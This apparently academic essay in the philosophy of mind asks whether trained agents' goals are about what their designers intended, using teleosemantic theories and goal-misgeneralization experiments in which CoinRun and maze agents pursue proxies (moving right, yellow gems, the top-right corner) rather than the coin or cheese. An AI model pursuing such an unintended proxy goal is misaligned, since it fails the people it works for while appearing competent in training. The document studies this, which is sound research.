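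In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky (2007) compares taste buds with a screwdriver. The screwdriver exists because of an idea in its designer's mind. Its consequences may include a cut hand, and its meaning depends on its users, since a murderer can use it as a weapon and a child as a chisel. Only its shape is in the screwdriver itself. Taste buds exist because, for thousands of generations, people who liked sugar ate fruit and had children. But their descendants inherited a molecular sensor connected to the brain's learning circuits, which makes them want more of the kind of food they have just eaten. Nothing in this mechanism refers to fitness. Yudkowsky argues that someone who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

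His main example is chocolate. Unlike the sweetened cola, chocolate contains the calories that its taste has always accompanied, so the taste signal is accurate even on Millikan's theory. But extra calories now do harm. The person eating the chocolate is therefore more like the couple with the condom than like the cola drinker.

The argument is persuasive against the idea that people secretly want to maximise their fitness. A biologist can still explain much animal behaviour by asking what would have maximised fitness, but that explains why an animal has its desires, not what it desires. As an argument against teleosemantics, however, it would prove too much. Teleosemanticists already agree that a state's content is not part of its physical shape. Only history distinguishes a genuine banknote from a perfect forgery, and a fact can likewise help determine what a state is about even if it lies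 in the past and outside the head.

The best teleosemantic reply is that selection favoured the desire because of a chain of effects, only one of which is the desire's content. Papineau describes a "concertina" of functions, in which the desire leads to sexual activity, then to conception and then to healthy offspring. To choose among them, he borrows a test from Neander, which picks out the effect whose absence would show that the part itself is malfunctioning. One function of the lungs is to get oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles get none, the heart may be at fault. If the lungs fail to put oxygen into the blood, the lungs are at fault, so this is the function peculiar to them. Likewise, a failure to conceive may be due to the reproductive organs, while Papineau thinks that only a lack of sexual activity shows that the desire itself is malfunctioning. On his theory, then, the desire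 is about sexual activity, and the couple with the condom have satisfied it.

He also explains why selection would favour desires for such immediate results. Working out the best way to leave descendants is difficult, and most of our ancestors could not have done it. But they could work out how to get food, warmth and sex, which correlated reasonably well with reproductive success.

Neander's test does not isolate sexual activity as neatly as Papineau suggests. A prisoner in solitary confinement may want sex and have none, although nothing is wrong with his desire. If we stipulate that his surroundings and the rest of his body are in order, a persistent failure to conceive would also point to a fault in the desire, and the test would no longer separate sex from conception. On a more exact version, a part's own function is the most immediate effect that the part, treated as a single unit,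 is supposed to produce. This rules out conception, but it may also rule out sex, since bodily movements come earlier in the causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial whether Papineau has fully solved the problem.

Papineau also concedes that a belief's content depends on which system we treat it as part of. If we regard someone's beliefs about possible sexual partners as part of a larger system for producing children, he says, they become beliefs about possible "co-conceivers". To get a single answer, we have to insist that only a state's place among beliefs and desires determines its content.

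A couple who use a condom act on their beliefs about each other, their plans for the evening and the condom in order to have sex without conceiving. A desire for children would not lead them to act this way. This supports Papineau's conclusion that their desire is about sex, but the argument relies on how their minds work now as well as on what selection favoured.

The couple may specifically want sex without pregnancy, and natural selection can hardly have favoured that desire. Critics raise the same problem with other novel desires, such as a man's wish to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that people build new desires out of concepts that already have content from simpler desires, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this answer still needs to be worked out in detail.

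### When a proxy is the better goal

If the desire for sex is not about reproduction, it may look like a bad copy of what evolution was selecting for. Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest a different explanation. They distinguished an agent's fitness, which was the experimenters' measure of how well its life had gone, from the reward it learned from. They then searched for the reward function that gave agents the highest average fitness:

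r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's life when it learns from reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over lives in the environments the agent might face. The candidate reward functions include one that copies fitness, so the best candidate always does at least as well as that one. The experiments were meant to find out how much better the best candidate could do and what it would reward.

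In one experiment, the agent moved around a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. It could see the worm only when it was on the same square. Whenever it ate a worm, its fitness rose by one and a new worm appeared at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned with a model built on the false assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected to find worms where it had found them before.

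Agents whose reward copied fitness got stuck and ate an average of about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function the researchers found led to about 409. It was a sum of two terms:

reward = 0.147 × (1 after eating, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term therefore rewards the agent for doing what it has not done recently, and its weight is almost seven times that of eating. This term kept the agent exploring even though the agent's beliefs about the worms remained wrong.

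A second experiment used two boxes that contained food when closed. The agent had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself, so the agent practised finding and opening them during the first half of its life and was ready when the food appeared. Under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more often but did not stop to eat.

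Singh and colleagues conclude that such rewards compensate for an agent's limitations. In the box experiment, the agent's life was generally too short for it to learn the best behaviour. In the worm experiment, the food was hidden and the agent's model was faulty. They say a simple fitness-based reward would have sufficed in the box experiment, given enough time and a suitable learning method. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it valued only its expected number of descendants. Caring about eating and sex has evolutionary value for an agent without that understanding.

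A proxy goal can therefore be the better design, so finding one is not evidence of a copying error. But a reward function that was best across one range of environments may do badly outside it. A desire for sex could have served our ancestors better than a desire for descendants and still lead to few births once people have reliable contraception. The experiments do not settle what an agent's goal is about, because the researchers compared rewards and did not look for goal states inside the agents. They do undermine one motive for the misrepresentation reading, the idea that a successful product of selection must contain the goal that selection favoured.

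### Evolution has no intended goal

The comparison between evolution and AI training is limited because, strictly speaking, evolution never had an intended goal for human appetites to depart from. Yudkowsky contrasts the screwdriver, which a designer imagined in use, with taste buds, which come from "a frozen history of ancestry". LessWrong's *Adaptation Executors* describes evolution as ultimately just a statistical fact about which ancestors reproduced.

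The designers of an AI system have a target in mind and can be disappointed, but for most teleosemanticists their intention alone does not settle what the system's goal is about. These philosophers want to explain how anything comes to be about anything in the first place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they cannot do this with functions that depend on a designer's intentions, because an intention is already about something. They can accept that a trained system has the function its designers gave it, as a screwdriver does, but they need a further argument to show that its goal is about what the designers wanted.

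## The game agent that runs past the coin

Unlike evolution, the people who train a game-playing agent can write down exactly what they want from it. In CoinRun, a video game in the style of Sonic, they want it to collect a coin. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well trained agents handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The character dies if it hits any obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

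In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used the game for one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was worth ten points and was always beside the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. They then put the coin in random accessible places and ran the agent with no further training. It still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result.

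In training, the agent earned points only for touching the coin, but whenever it touched the coin, it also reached the end of the level.

### How often the agent gets the coin anyway

An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent.

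Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline. They calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it couldn't see the coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level hit the coin somewhat more often than that. Survival skills explain this gap less easily, because the baseline agent ignores the coin but isn't clumsy. The coin may have attracted the trained agent slightly.

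When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents were much less likely to miss it, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere. The share of informative levels needed varies by game. In the three small maze games of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the standard training method needed about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third.

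These results show that a network of this kind can learn to recognise a coin and head for it, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation of the original failure. The agent trained only on coins in a fixed position didn't need to learn this.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the path that a trained system takes through a new environment. One treats the system as an *agent* pursuing some goal. The other treats it as a *device*, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action without reference to any goal. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the definition averages over them:

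P_agent(path) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P_device(path) = Σ P(path | rule) × P(rule)

The sums run over all candidate goals and all candidate rules. P(goal) and P(rule) are how likely each candidate seemed before anyone watched the system. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if the system's reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation, on average, gives the system's paths the higher probability.

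The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid in which any accessible square could be the goal. A device could sense only the kind of square directly ahead of it. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was an agent's when the path led straight from a random starting point to the goal's former location, and 0.07 when the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers had scripted these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose.

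The same method can infer which goal an agent has. Suppose there are only two candidates, the coin and the end of the level. They start out equally likely, and each test level forces the agent to choose between them. A popular assumption is that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(reward). If reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and missing it brings 0, then:

P(run to the end | the goal is the end) = e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73

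P(run to the end | the goal is the coin) = 1 / (e + 1) ≈ 0.27

Each run to the end therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "end" by e, about 2.72. After five runs the odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

That figure depends heavily on the size of the reward. With a reward of ten points, as in the actual game, a single run would already give odds of about 22,000 to 1.

The example also leaves out the comparison with devices. A rule that always heads for the end predicts all five runs. If the only devices are this rule and one that always heads for the coin, and both start out equally likely, the device explanation gives the five runs a probability of one half. The agent explanation gives them about one tenth, so the definition would classify the runner as a device. Favouring the agent explanation would take more varied tests, in which no simple rule could produce the same paths.

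### An interpreter who considers only goals

Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and goals best make sense of its behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance, from which Shah and colleagues took part of their definition, is a version of it. The calculation above is also interpretationist, but it searches only for the best goal and assumes that the agent sees and believes correctly. When the agent runs past the coin, the calculation can therefore explain the behaviour only by assigning the agent a different goal.

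We can see the effect of this restriction by adding a third candidate, an agent that wants the coin but mistakes the end of the level for it.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a run to the end | Relative odds after five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the end | 0.73 | 148 |
| Wants the coin and recognises it | 0.27 | 1 |
| Wants the coin and mistakes the end for it | 0.73 | 148 |

Five runs are strong evidence against an agent that wants the coin and recognises it. But they leave the other two hypotheses equally likely, and even five thousand runs would not distinguish between them. The earlier calculation gave a firm answer only because it left out the mistaken coin-seeker.

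An interpreter could break the tie by preferring the explanation that involves fewer errors. If the agent is seeking the coin, it makes a gross error in level after level, sometimes with the coin on the screen, even though it sees monsters and lava well enough to avoid them. This is a reasonable argument that the agent has a different goal, but it relies on a general policy of assuming that others make few errors. That policy works well for people but may work badly for a neural network, which may learn to recognise one object and not another, depending on what its training required.

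The false-belief reading explains the agent's behaviour less well. An agent that recognised coins and wrongly believed that the coin was at the end of the level would have no reason to run past one on the way, or to stay at the wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues' network also chooses each action from the current frame alone, so it would have to form this belief afresh from each frame, including frames that show the coin somewhere else.

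### Training as selection

According to teleosemantics, the content of the agent's goal depends on its history. This account applies to a neural network only if training resembles natural selection in the right way.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between Steve Petersen and John Wentworth about research on the insides of neural networks, explains how the approach would work. Suppose a network has a pattern of activity that usually occurs when there is a horse in the picture, but sometimes when there is a cow at night. Correlations alone lead back to the disjunction problem, so they suggest asking what training optimized the pattern to do. If training shaped it to occur when horses are present, it represents horses, and its response to the cow is an error. Petersen wants to extend this kind of account to "conative" representations, which represent how a system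 would like the world to be. Wentworth isn't committed to this account of function, but he values it because it at least allows a representation to be wrong.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the same idea to a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. It proposes that the function of a set of weights depends on how those weights helped reduce the model's errors in training. It also notes that mutations in evolution are random, whereas training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces error. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it unclear whether language models undergo selection in the relevant sense, but adds that on some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's, learning is enough.

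The difference doesn't seem to matter here. These theories require that a feature persist because of its effects, which can happen whether or not the variations arise at random. A CoinRun agent in training does try actions partly at random, and the algorithm makes the ones that lead to reward more likely.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, develops the comparison in the most detail. He argues that when feedback preserves a combination of weights because of its effects, those weights acquire the function of producing those effects. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leaking gas hose may stay broken because its fumes overcome anyone who comes to repair it, but overcoming them is not the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea in counting natural selection and learning from feedback among the processes that create functions.

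Butlin thinks that having a goal requires more than having a function, and that goals belong to whole systems. A heart has a function but no goal. The same is true of an image classifier that learns from one labelled picture at a time, because its answers never affect which picture comes next. A system has a goal only if its learning is sensitive to how its actions lead to later situations and rewards. The CoinRun agent meets this condition because it learned to jump over monsters, which let it survive to reach the coin later. It still has a goal after training stops, because that learning still explains its actions.

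On Butlin's account, that goal seems to be greater reward over an episode. The agent that runs past the coin would then be failing at its own goal, which sounds like the misrepresentation reading. But Butlin doesn't intend his account to describe what it means for a person to have a goal in mind. The goal he describes is closer to a success metric than to a target state.

A teleosemanticist identifies the target by asking which effect of running right led training to preserve that behavior. The agent earned every reward by touching the coin, and without the coin, running to the end would have earned nothing. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* running to the end but selection *for* touching the coin. On a theory like Millikan's, the agent's goal is therefore about the coin, and an agent that runs past it is failing by its own standard.

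### Two reward rules, one network

Suppose a second laboratory trains a CoinRun agent with a different rule, which gives ten points and ends the level when the character reaches the spot at the far right, whatever is there. In every training level the coin is on that spot, so the coin rule and the end rule return the same reward at every step. Suppose both laboratories also use the same levels, initial weights and seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in a program.

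Each update in training computes new weights from the old ones:

w′ = U(w, o, a, r, z)

Here w stands for the old weights and w′ for the new ones, o for what the agent observed, a for its actions, r for its rewards and z for the random numbers. The rule that produced r does not appear. Since both laboratories start with the same w, their agents take the same actions, see the same frames, receive the same rewards and end up with the same w′. This is equally true of the next update and every later one, so training produces two identical networks. (In practice, rounding differences between computers might creep in, but they would have nothing to do with the reward rule.)

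The two agents will behave alike in any level anyone builds, so interpretationism implies that they have the same goal. Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory does too, because the same things now cause the same states in both networks. Neander's theory seems to imply this as well, since the networks are sensitive to the same features, and on Butlin's account both agents pursue reward. Millikan's theory, applied as above, implies that one agent's goal is the coin and the other's is the end of the level, so running past a coin is a mistake only for the first.

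If a theory assigns these agents different content, the difference must come from what caused the reward or what the designers intended, because nothing else differs. These two can conflict. A programmer who wants an agent to collect coins might instead reward it for reaching the end because that rule is shorter. The content would then be "end" if it depends on the cause of the reward, but "coin" if it depends on the programmer's intention.

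Relying on the cause of the reward is difficult because that cause has several steps. The character touches the coin, and the program detects the contact and sends the number ten to the learning algorithm. Only the number affects the weights, and it is the same in both laboratories. Millikan could reply that the frog's case is similar, since the look of a fly sets off the frog's tongue but the signal is about food. But food nourished the frog, which a pellet could not do. The coin does nothing for the agent beyond triggering the reward, so there is less reason to single out the coin rather than the reward.

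A different problem with intentions is deciding whose count. Cobbe and colleagues built the game for agents that would collect the coin. Langosco and colleagues wanted to demonstrate an agent that would miss it, so theirs did roughly what they hoped. Most teleosemanticists also can't start from intentions, because intentions already have content, which is what they are trying to explain.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a way for a designer to convey the intended goal to an agent. They let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin in new positions, but gave it no rewards. A proprietary algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. This choice added one bit of information that the rewards in the original training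 levels could not have provided. After further training on the coin function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

The example of the two laboratories is a variation on Fodor's complaint about properties that always occur together, which Cappelen and Dever discuss in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). It adds a difference in what causes the reward, but is set up so that this difference leaves no trace in the agent.

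The two CoinRun networks also differ from Swampman, the accidental copy of himself that Davidson imagined. On a historical theory, Swampman's states have no content because he has no history. Butlin accepts this kind of verdict and holds that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. But both networks have histories, and those histories match in everything that ever affected the weights. Someone who denies that Swampman has thoughts may still hesitate to attribute different goals to the two networks.

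*The Concept of Representation in ML* recounts Shea's view that Swampman's states would acquire content once he began to learn from feedback. Something similar seems true of the two networks. If both laboratories resumed training with the coins moved, the coin rule would stop rewarding runs to the end, and the networks' weights would soon diverge. A difference in content would then correspond to a difference between the agents. Before that, it is more plausible that training left open whether their goal was the coin or the end, and only how the agent works now could settle it.

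### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues' agent has two main parts. The *actor* chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the reward still to come, with later rewards counting slightly less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation; r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps; E is the average over what might happen; and γ is 0.999. A ten-point coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is therefore worth about nine points now. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. The actor and the critic both get their information from one network that processes the image.

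To find out what affected the critic's value estimates, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also traced which parts of the image most affected the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

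They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. An actor that valued the same position as the critic would have stopped at that spot or come back to it.

"Move right" describes what the actor does more accurately than "reach the end." In an earlier account of the project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues called "move right" an action-space proxy, meaning that it concerns the agent's own movements rather than a simple feature of the image, such as a yellow coin.

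The critic's estimate is an indicator state, and its content is fairly clear. It is a forecast of reward, because training repeatedly compares it with the reward that follows and corrects the difference. In the simplest version of this kind of learning, which Butlin describes for the values of actions, the correction is proportional to:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next situation. When the agent stands at an end wall with no coin beside it, the critic forecasts a large reward and none comes. The forecast is false. This assumes that such estimates are representations at all, which some philosophers of cognitive science would deny. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) argues against them that research using reinforcement learning can be given a representational interpretation.

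The verdict on the critic doesn't depend on teleosemantics. One reader of Petersen and Wentworth's dialogue rejected their appeal to selection and proposed that a state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. The critic's estimate at the empty wall is a bad prediction. The two laboratories cause no difficulty here either, because both critics forecast reward and the content of the forecast is the same. At an end wall without a coin, that forecast is false in the laboratory that rewards collecting coins and true in the one that rewards reaching the end.

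The critic is less clearly wrong to ignore a coin in the middle of a level. It predicts the reward that this actor will get, and this actor collects such coins only when they are in its way.

The actor outputs probabilities for its possible moves, which include no forecast that could be false. To misrepresent the coin, the actor would have to treat something else as the coin. But it passes the wall, where the coin used to be, as readily as it passes the coin, so it seems to mistake nothing for its goal. It is better described as pursuing a different goal, which is to get further to the right.

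The result of 114 out of 114 is weaker evidence than it seems. In training, touching the coin always ended the level, so the agent could not learn what to do afterwards. An agent that mistook the wall for the coin might therefore also have kept running. Moving right may also be only a habit, although the agent's skill in getting round obstacles makes it look more like a goal.

### A critic that nobody consults

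The critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, so deleting it would not change how the agent runs. One could therefore object that the critic's mistakes are not the agent's. They may not be mistakes at all, since, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* emphasises, what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it, and nothing now uses the critic's estimate.

On a historical theory, a state keeps its content after its user disappears. The fuel gauge in a scrapped car can still wrongly read "full". The critic likewise still misrepresents, because the training algorithm used the critic's estimates as forecasts of reward, and that history still explains why it produces them.

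But the objection is right about why the agent misses the coin. During training, when the critic guided the actor's learning, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the critic's high estimate there was correct. The estimate became false only after the researchers moved the coin, and by then the actor was no longer learning from it. The critic's false estimates therefore did not cause the agent to run past the coin, and are a second failure in addition to the actor's.

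The actor and critic are not completely separate, because they share the network that processes the image. If that network never learned to distinguish coins from other things, both may be missing that information. The agent does slightly better than one that cannot see the coin, which suggests that some information about the coin gets through, but the experiments don't show where it goes.

The diagnosis would be different for an agent that chooses actions by their estimated value. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games and one of Butlin's main examples, estimates how much reward each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. If an agent like this ran past a coin because it estimated that the empty end of the level would bring more reward, a false estimate would explain its behavior. Someone watching might be unable to tell it from Langosco and colleagues'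 agent.

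## Two maze agents

In CoinRun, the agent could be heading for an object or for a place. Langosco and colleagues also built a test in which location doesn't help, so the agent has to choose between an object's colour and its shape. The agent is a mouse that sees its maze from above. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random spot in each maze and was the only source of reward. Then they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line.

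The mouse went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. The researchers count this as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the mouse to seek lines, since going to the gem would be the intended behavior if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things.

The mouse may have wanted yellow lines and mistaken the gem for one, or it may have wanted yellow things from the start. Less obviously, it may have wanted a yellow line and chosen the gem as the nearest substitute, since this test had no yellow lines. Similarly, a customer who wants yellow roses but finds only yellow tulips and red roses may buy the tulips without mistaking them for roses.

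Training does not separate these possibilities, because the rewarded object was always both yellow and a line. A mouse that seeks yellow things, one that seeks lines and one that seeks only yellow lines would all take the same path and earn the same ten points. In CoinRun, a follower of Millikan could at least say that touching the coin caused the reward, while running right only led up to it. Here colour and shape belong to the same object, so this is a purer case of Fodor's complaint about properties that always occur together.

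### Retraining the mouse

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out what causes the preference for the gem. They first found a flaw in the original test. The program shrinks each picture of the maze from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it, so each square of a large maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in only about 20%. The original mouse had therefore often gone to the only object it could see, and 89% probably overstates its preference for the gem.

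They then built a simpler maze, five squares by five, in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. The first mouse they trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They trained 100 mice this way, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and picks the training levels. They tested each mouse on the same 1,000 new levels. A mouse heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference.

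Most of the 100 mice strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many mice went for the green line and others still went for the gem. Nearly all of them remained good at getting through the maze.

The explanation lies in how each picture reaches the network, as three grids of numbers, or colour channels, for red, green and blue. A yellow line is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue, so a mouse can learn to find it through either red or green, a choice Ramanauskas and Şimşek call arbitrary. They suggest that mice relying on the red channel prefer the gem to the green line, which barely shows in that channel, and that mice relying on the green channel prefer the green line.

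Color channels cannot fully explain the agents' preferences. A yellow gem is as bright as a green line in the green channel, so an agent that relies on green and prefers the line must be responding to something else, perhaps the shape. When the researchers retrained the agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, about half preferred each. Their preference between the lines accounted for only about half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). Agent-8894, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

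In another experiment, 512 mice learned to reach a white line, which is bright in all three colour channels. The researchers list two of them as outliers for not preferring the white line to a yellow one, so yellow's lack of blue seems to have mattered to most of the others. Yet only one capable mouse strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If only colour channels mattered, the white gem should have done as well as the white line, so shape apparently mattered too.

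In other mazes, agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, either one object or two in succession, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs. They fitted a score to each object for each agent, assuming, as in the CoinRun calculation, that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(score). The choices were fairly consistent: scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the rest. Shape generally affected these scores more than colour did. Brown and Young used a different network from Langosco and colleagues. They also trained each agent with only one seed, so their result does not show how much the preference would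 vary on retraining.

### One reward and many targets

Unlike the two laboratories in the CoinRun example, which used different reward rules and ended up with the same network, the 100 mice had the same reward rule and ended up with different networks. Training rewarded every mouse for reaching yellow lines, so if a goal's content comes from what training rewarded, all 100 have the same goal. A mouse that takes the gem and a mouse that takes the green line then both fail by the same standard.

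This position is consistent. The mice could share a goal but recognise it differently, just as two people can wait for the same friend at a station, one looking for his red coat and the other for his limp. If a stranger in a red coat steps off the train, only the person looking for the coat will mistake him for the friend.

But the person who looked for the coat would give up that clue on seeing the stranger's face. She can recognise her friend in other ways, so it makes sense to say she was looking for him and not for a coat. Dretske required a similar ability of any creature whose states are about distant things. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the mice can correct themselves like this. Saying that a particular mouse wants yellow lines therefore adds little to an explanation of its behaviour, and we learn more by finding out which channel it relies on.

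A defender of historical theories could reply that the seed is part of a mouse's history too. Brightness in the green channel may have led one mouse to the reward during training, and brightness in the red channel another, so the two could have different goals. However, this reply relies on the mechanism to determine each mouse's goal. In Sober's toy, the holes that sort the balls by size exist before anyone shakes the tube. In a neural network, the equivalent of the holes forms during training, so the way to find out which feature training selected for is to see which feature the network came to use.

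Brown and Young's model of how preferences form illustrates the point. They describe an object by a list of its features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. If an agent starts out valuing nothing and trains fully on an object g, the model implies that another object x acquires the value

V(x) = (1/τ) × (x · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

Here τ is a constant and S is a table of numbers describing how readily this kind of network learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The value of x therefore depends on how similar x and g are to the network. Training history determines g, but S also depends on the network, so someone who knew only what the agent had trained on could not predict what else it would pursue.

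Theories based on the trained mechanism can more easily account for differences between seeds. On Neander's theory, the state that guides each mouse is about the feature its network is sensitive to, so different mice can have different targets. On interpretationism, each mouse has whatever goal best fits its choices. Both theories favour the different-goal reading, though the goal may be one that no designer thought of. For example, a mouse's target might be anything "bright in the red channel", a category that includes yellow, red, purple and white things and is neither a colour nor a shape in the ordinary sense.

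Even these theories may not pick out a single target for a mouse that responds to a mixture of brightness and shape. Bergman suggested that the frog's signal has no fully determinate content, and a similar claim seems more plausible for the mouse than for the frog. If it is true, there might be no fact to discover about whether going to the gem was a mistake, even for someone who knew every weight in the network and every maze it trained on.

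### Cheese in the corner

For their other maze agent, Langosco and colleagues put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region at the upper right. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because an agent that went straight to the corner would already have missed some of the cheese in training.

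*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* offers one explanation, based on new agents in a rebuilt version of the maze and on a proof. Suppose that heading for the corner loses reward in only a small share α of the training levels. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward of a policy that always heads for the corner is at most α below the best possible. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one, because the training levels contain too little evidence against the policy to rule it out.

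The paper's remedy uses regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. An adversary keeps choosing levels with high regret, so a mouse that ignores cheese meets more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Agents trained this way misgeneralized less often, although some still did.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside Langosco and colleagues' fifteen networks. Each was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese in a region whose size ranged across networks from one square to fifteen by fifteen. Most of the study concerns the network trained with a five-by-five region, not the one whose cheese never moved. The networks trained with regions of one square and two by two did not pursue cheese outside the top right five-by-five area at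 all.

The researchers ran the five-by-five mouse in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside the training region and the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it usually headed for the top right, sometimes stopping short of the corner.

Whether the mouse went to the cheese depended on the maze. The researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, or near the fork by either walking distance or straight-line distance. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because a mouse choosing the best route should not be drawn to cheese that is just behind a wall but a long walk away. But leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only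 to 81.7%.

### Editing the mouse's network

About halfway through, the network has converted each picture of the maze into 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and picked out eleven that appeared to mark where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese within a maze, the high values in the eleven channels moved with it.

To test whether the mouse used this information, they replaced the eleven channels with values the network had produced in another maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route largely through the position of the cheese, but other information seems to have some effect.

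A second test, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, gave weaker results. Swapping in values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the researchers say they had expected a stronger result.

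They could also redirect the mouse by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers, in a channel they call channel 55, often sent it to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. To measure this, they took the path to a chosen square and averaged the probabilities of the moves along it:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of moves and p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the mouse makes each one. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right, and sometimes the edit had no effect.

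So this mouse's network can carry the cheese's position, in a form that can affect its route, while the mouse runs to the corner. This makes it hard to argue that the mouse mistakes the corner for the cheese. The false-belief reading fits no better, since the network has the cheese's position right. With the CoinRun agent, by contrast, it was unclear how much information about the coin got through.

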